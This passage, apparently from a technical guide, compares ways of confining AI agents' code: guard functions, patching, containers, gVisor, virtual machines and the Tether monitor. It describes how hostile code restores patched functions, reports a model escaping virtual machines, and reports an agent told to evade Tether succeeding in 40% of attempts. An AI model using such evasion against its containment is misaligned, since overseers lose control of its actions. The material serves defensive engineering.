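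A guard function can make the correct decision even when information is missing from the request it receives. When Shaw deliberately removed the arguments from requests, the decision stayed the same in 97 of 217 cases, and only a comparison with the original request revealed the fault. Tests for a guard function should therefore check both its decision and whether the arguments it receives match those in the script.

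Refusing after every failure blocks some legitimate work. Oathpost's strict setting would also refuse a large integer in an argument that has no limit. The error message should distinguish a failed check from a forbidden action. Otherwise, a model may give up on a permitted task or try to get around a rule that doesn't exist.

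## Rewriting compared with isolation by the operating system

A guard function runs inside the program and receives the real arguments, so it can apply a precise rule, but code that gets past it is already inside the host program. A developer can also enforce rules in the running interpreter, around the process or around the whole machine. A check further out is harder for the agent's code to interfere with, but it receives less information about what the code is doing.

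### One upload, checked in four places

Suppose that an agent's script sends a customer list to an outside address, using a tool that the host program provides:

```python
send_report(to="partner@example.org", attachment="customers.csv")
```

A rewriter turns this line into a call to `_call`, with `send_report` as the first argument. The guard function receives the tool, the recipient and the file name, so it can enforce a rule that customer data goes only to colleagues.

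A check in the interpreter applies to the library functions that `send_report` uses. It receives a request to open `customers.csv` and later a request to connect to a mail server. Neither request includes the recipient, so the developer would also have to patch the mail library to get it.

When Python code emails a file, the kernel receives system calls from the process to open the file, connect to a numeric address and send bytes. If the connection is encrypted, the mail library has already encrypted those bytes, so the kernel can't identify the recipient from them. A check outside a virtual machine can inspect only network packets and reads from the virtual disk.

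| Place | Examples | What a check receives | What it misses | What an attacker holds once it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source | RestrictedPython, STELP | A call and its arguments | Operations inside libraries | The host program's memory and its user's permissions |
| Interpreter | Hermetic, safepyrun 0.2.11 | Library calls and audit events | Compiled code, most changes in memory | The same |
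| Process | Containers, sandtrap's `"kernel"` setting | System calls | The purpose of an action, all changes in memory | The whole machine, if the kernel has a flaw |
| Machine | Virtual machines | Packets and disk blocks | Individual files, processes and calls | The host machine and other virtual machines on it |

An old complaint about operating systems is that they lack information about what happens inside a program. Schneider, Morrisett and Harper, in *A Language-Based Approach to Security*, use the email viruses Melissa and Love Bug as an example. Each hid a script in a message, and the mail program ran the script with all the user's permissions when the user opened the message. The kernel could not intervene because it doesn't implement messages. A separate monitor can only apply rules about events that reach it, and each check takes extra time because the processor has to switch between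 programs and copy data.

### Hermetic and PyMOP: patching compared with rewriting

Hermetic is an example of run-time patching. Before the program starts, it replaces Python's functions for using files, opening network connections and starting other programs. If a library then tries to download something or write a cache into the user's home folder, it gets an error that names the blocked function. This is useful for unit tests, which are supposed to run without contacting real services.

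Like other run-time patches, Hermetic's don't intercept calls made by compiled code or through references saved before patching. Submitted code can also search memory for the original functions and restore them. An optional "sealed" mode makes this harder but doesn't prevent it. Hermetic's documentation states that the tool is "not a security boundary". For hostile code, it recommends using Hermetic inside a container or similar sandbox, where it can report violations earlier and more clearly than the kernel would.

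*A Generic and Efficient Python Runtime Verification System and its Large-scale Evaluation* (Shen, Yaseen and colleagues, 2025) includes a large comparison of patching and tree rewriting for software testing. It presents PyMOP, which monitors a project's tests as they run and reports incorrect uses of Python and its libraries. One of PyMOP's 73 rules detects programs that check a file with `os.access` and then open it, which leaves the same gap between check and use that a file guard has to avoid.

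PyMOP can insert its monitoring in three ways. It can patch Python functions in memory, combine this with a tool that replaces methods of built-in types such as lists, or combine it with rewriting the syntax tree. Shen and colleagues tried all three on 1,463 open-source projects. The version with tree rewriting failed in 239 of them, or 16%. On the other 1,224 projects, the results were:

| | Patching | Patching, including built-in types | Patching and tree rewriting |
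|---|---|---|---|
| Average time to insert the monitoring | 0.52 s | 0.47 s | 7.52 s |
| Longest time | 4.06 s | 3.94 s | 103.55 s |
| Violations in Python's own code | 14 | 68 | 22 |
| Violations in third-party libraries | 263 | 4,059 | 3,575 |
| Violations in the project | 465 | 1,686 | 1,335 |

Tree rewriting took about 15 times as long to set up, because PyMOP had to parse and change so much code. Once the tests were running, the three methods were about equally fast. The set-up time would hardly matter for an agent's script of 20 lines. STELP's developers measured a total delay of a fifth of a millisecond for the median program.

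Adding tree rewriting to ordinary patching raised the number of violations found from 742 to 4,932, probably because Python doesn't let a program replace the methods of built-in types in the usual way, whereas a rewriter can change the code that calls them. But patching the built-in types directly found 5,813 in a fraction of the time, so rewriting has no general advantage in coverage over patching.

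The tree method found most of its violations in libraries, which it could check because PyMOP rewrites them too. RestrictedPython and sandtrap rewrite only the submitted script. A host program could in principle also rewrite the Python libraries on its allow-list to check what happens inside them. This would have helped Agenta.

Experience with DynaPyt, an older analysis tool that changes source code, suggests that it is difficult to rewrite libraries too. When DynaPyt also covered libraries, it worked in only 935 of the projects and took an average of 34 minutes longer than PyMOP's patching. Shen and colleagues consider rewriting too risky for Python's own source code, where it often causes unexpected errors and endless circular references. Rewriting would still not cover compiled libraries such as the core of NumPy.

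These figures measure monitoring, not security. PyMOP looks for mistakes that nobody has tried to hide, and a method that catches most of them can still leave a gap that an attacker could use. PyMOP also misses whatever happens before the test framework loads it. In testing, this means a few missing bug reports, but in a guard it would be a serious gap. Shen and colleagues inspected 240 of the violations PyMOP reported by hand and found that about half were real bugs and 43% were false alarms.

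### Containers

In a container, the Linux kernel gives a group of ordinary processes a separate view of the computer's files, network and other processes. Code in the container can list only the container's processes and open only the folders that the developer has made available. Anthropic's *Securely deploying AI agents* gives an example of a strict configuration in which the container has no network, its files are read-only apart from two temporary folders, and its code runs as a user without administrator rights. The container can use at most two processors, 2 gigabytes of memory and 100 processes. A system-call filter, which sandtrap also uses, blocks further operations.

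These protections depend on the host's kernel, which the container shares. The code makes its system calls directly to that kernel, so a flaw in any call the filter allows may give an attacker control of the whole machine. Protection also depends on the container's configuration. For example, a container doesn't protect the files in the user's home folder if that folder is mounted inside it.

A developer can get similar protection without Docker. *sandbubble* (Stowers, 2026) describes a single Python file that runs agent-written code with read-only system folders and one writable folder, so the code can't access the user's home folder or login keys. The sandbox starts with almost no delay. Stowers considers it suitable for a company's internal agents but not for hostile input from the public, because it relies on the kernel and leaves network access on by default.

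### gVisor

gVisor puts a second kernel between the program and Linux. This component, the Sentry, runs as an ordinary program and contains its own version of Linux's system calls, written in the memory-safe language Go. If a script asks for its process number, for example, the Sentry answers from its own table and Linux never receives the request. According to gVisor's introduction to its design, the Sentry never passes a system call through to the host. A program therefore can't use any feature of Linux that the Sentry lacks.

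Some requests do need the host. A helper process called the Gofer manages the container's files and gives the Sentry access to them. The Sentry makes a limited set of system calls to the host, and by default it can't create network connections there. To escape, an attacker would usually have to exploit a flaw in the Sentry and then another in Linux. So the developer must trust the Sentry and the Gofer, but depends on far less of the host's kernel than with an ordinary container.

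The protection slows some programs considerably. Anthropic estimates that pure calculation runs at full speed, simple system calls take about twice as long, and programs that constantly open and close files can be 10 to 200 times slower. A script that analyses one table would hardly slow down, but a build tool that reads thousands of small files might become unusable.

### Virtual machines

A virtual machine has its own kernel and runs on simulated hardware. The processor separates its memory from the host's, and a program called the hypervisor manages the boundary. An attacker who takes over the kernel inside still controls only the virtual machine. Because it needs a second kernel, a virtual machine takes longer to start and uses more memory than a container, although Firecracker, a system for small virtual machines, can start one in under 125 milliseconds with less than 5 megabytes of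 extra memory.

With a virtual machine, the developer has to trust the hypervisor and the code that imitates disks, network cards and other devices. gVisor's *Security Model* points out that this code can be more complex than a simple system call, and that some of it often runs on the host without a sandbox. gVisor's developers have an interest in the comparison, but Anthropic also warns that virtual machines aren't automatically safer. Firecracker leaves out devices that most programs don't need, which leaves less device code to attack. Dinaburg (2026), in *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents*, reports that a capable model escaped from virtual machines meant to contain it in 2026 tests. A host that runs agents should therefore hold as little of value as possible, even if each agent has its own virtual machine.

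### What remains inside the boundary

Hostile code in a container or virtual machine can do damage without escaping, because it can use every file, key and connection the developer has put there. In the upload example, the customer list would be inside the sandbox because the agent needs it for its work.

Anthropic recommends keeping access keys out of the sandbox and having a proxy on the host add them to the agent's requests. The proxy can also restrict the code to a list of permitted sites. But over an encrypted connection, it ordinarily sees only the site's name, which the agent's code supplies and can misstate. To read the requests, the proxy has to decrypt the traffic, which requires the developer to install the proxy's certificate inside the sandbox. Without decryption, a proxy that permits the mail service can't distinguish a message to a colleague from one to an outsider.

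### What each method can enforce in theory

A check may fail to reach a decision even when all the necessary information is available. In *Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms*, Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider (2006) worked out which policies three methods can enforce for every possible program. They modelled programs as Turing machines, the standard mathematical model of a computer.

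The first method, static analysis, has to accept or refuse a program before it runs. It can enforce a rule that a program finishes within 100 steps, because the checker can simulate those steps, but it can't exactly enforce a rule that a program never writes to the part of a disk that starts the computer. Determining whether an arbitrary program ever makes such a write is equivalent to the halting problem, which no algorithm can solve. To block every such write, a static checker has to be stricter than the rule and refuse some harmless programs, as *SeqMaestro* does when it bans every use of `open`.

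A run-time monitor can enforce a rule against writing to disk by stopping the program when it is about to do so. A rewriter can enforce the same rule by building the monitor into the program.

Rewriting can also enforce some policies that no monitor can. Suppose a folder contains a secret file, and the policy requires each program to behave exactly as if the file weren't there. A monitor would have to compare the program's behaviour with its behaviour without the file, which in general can't be done in finite time. A rewriter avoids the comparison by changing every request for the folder's contents so that the result omits the secret file. This prevents programs from reacting to the file and doesn't affect the behaviour of those that would have ignored it.

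This advantage is smaller in practice than in theory. A container can get the same effect by giving the process a folder without the file, and sandtrap's redirected file functions can do so too. Both change the program's environment without changing its code, a method that the 2006 classification doesn't treat separately. No rewriter can enforce every policy, either, such as the requirement that a program finish on at least one possible input.

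The result also assumes a correct rewriter. Hamlen and colleagues count a policy as enforceable by rewriting if some rewriter produces only programs that obey the policy and preserves the behavior of programs that already obeyed it. The theorem shows whether such a rewriter can exist, but does not guarantee that any particular rewriter is correct. RestrictedPython broke the first condition when its transformer overlooked positional-only parameters. The toy rewriter in the first section breaks the second because it changes what `locals()` returns in a harmless program.

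A rewriter must also stop the program from altering or bypassing the inserted checks. Schneider and colleagues describe an early rewriter for Java programs that relied on Java's type rules, which prevented the program from changing the monitor's variables or jumping past its checks. Another rewriter, for Intel processors, added memory protection for the same purpose. The encouraging results for Java don't carry over to Python, which has no comparable protection. RestrictedPython has to create that protection with its own rules, and most of its recorded flaws were gaps in these rules.

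### Tether: inferring actions from system calls

Hamlen and colleagues also distinguish a lack of computing power from a lack of information. If a mechanism can't observe the events that a policy is about, more computing power won't let it enforce the policy. A monitor that receives only system calls has this problem, because it has to infer from them what the program is doing.

Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues (2026), in *Tether*, built such a monitor for agents that run terminal commands. In their example, an agent uploads a harmless status report, copies a confidential inventory into it, and runs the same upload command again. The monitor should allow the first upload and refuse the second.

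Tether runs each command on a disposable layer over the file system, records its system calls and holds any outgoing request at a proxy. It then translates the record into 11 kinds of action, such as read, copy and upload. If a process reads one file and then writes another, Tether treats this as a copy and gives the second file the first one's confidentiality label. In the example, the report becomes confidential and the second upload breaks the policy. Tether makes the file changes permanent and releases the requests only if the policy allows every action.

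The translation is partly guesswork. If a script reads `a.txt` and then writes something unrelated to `b.txt`, Tether still labels `b.txt` as if it contained `a.txt`. Sistla and colleagues chose this deliberately because the alternative is to miss real leaks.

Tether was tested on replays of recorded coding-agent runs from two benchmarks, with one set of rules for both. It blocked all 344 attacks that were within its scope and wrongly stopped 74 of 1,590 harmless runs, or 4.7%. In 17 of those 74, the agent had run a command, such as a search through every file on the computer, that opened some secret files, so Tether had to assume that the agent had read them. Another 50 involved changes to protected files that the task hadn't asked for, and many users would probably want to hear about those.

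The perfect score excludes attacks that used databases or background processes, which Tether can block but can't yet analyse. It also excludes attacks whose harm lies only in their content. If an agent is allowed to edit a program and adds harmful code to it, the system calls look like those of any other edit. Sistla and colleagues estimate that 28.2% of the runs in one benchmark and 22.1% in the other need a person or another model to inspect the content.

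Tether's security depends on a good deal of software, including the kernel, the tracing tool, the proxy and its translation from system calls to actions. An agent instructed to get around early versions succeeded in 40% of its attempts, because the translation missed some ways of handling files. After two rounds of repairs, the agent no longer succeeded.

Although Tether relies on guesswork, it can control shell commands and compiled programs, which a Python rewriter can't. Tether also observes what a script does while running. A language model that checked the same commands before they ran caught 91.6% of the attacks, but missed some that were hidden inside scripts. A guard function would only partly solve this problem, because it receives the text that a script writes to a file but can't trace where the text came from without labels like Tether's.

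### Tools outside the sandbox

A developer can avoid much of this guesswork by moving tools out of the sandbox. The agent's code then sends its `send_report` request, with the recipient and the attachment, to a service outside it. The service receives the same arguments as a guard function would, and the agent's code can't tamper with the service's check. Anthropic recommends this arrangement because the service can hold the credentials. Monty's host functions work similarly.

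Rewriting provides more information than isolation by the operating system only when an operation stays inside the process. If a script deletes a column from a table in the user's notebook, no system call or network packet records the change. A guard function can block the deletion, but a container can only prevent it by keeping the script away from the whole notebook.

### The cost of restrictions that agents aren't told about

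In *Permission Denied*, Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026) measured how much work agents lost and how much more they spent under operating-system restrictions. They ran 12 coding agents on 89 terminal tasks, three times each, at three levels of restriction. At the first level, the agent had administrator rights, full network access and writable files. The second removed the administrator rights and blocked the usual ways of regaining them. The third also made the system folders read-only, limited privileges further and sent all traffic through a proxy that allowed about 200 sites.

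Linux enforced these limits on every process the agent started, so the agent couldn't avoid them by running another program. Before each run, probes confirmed that the limits were working. Davidovich and colleagues measured the drawbacks of the restrictions, not how well they would stop an attacker. The agent could still read files everywhere, for example, so this configuration protects system files from changes but doesn't keep their contents secret.

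Under the strictest level, every agent's success rate fell, by 7.1 to 18.3 percentage points, and its running cost rose by 16% to 167%. Seven tasks became impossible. On the other 82, the average success rate fell from 72.5% to 65.1%. Removing administrator rights alone lowered it to 66.9%, so most of the loss came from this milder restriction, presumably because many tasks involve installing software.

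The agents rarely gave up. Most of the additional failures were runs that ran out of time or ended with a wrong solution. Davidovich and colleagues examined 200 runs more closely and found that nearly all the added cost came from workarounds, such as building a tool from source after the agent couldn't install it. Runs that hit the network limit averaged 10.5 refused connections.

Nobody had told the agents about the policy, and a blocked site returned only the error code 403 (Forbidden), which doesn't show whether the site or a policy refused the request. A guard function can return an error message that includes the rule and a permitted alternative. Clearer messages might prevent some of the wasted attempts, but *Permission Denied* didn't test this.
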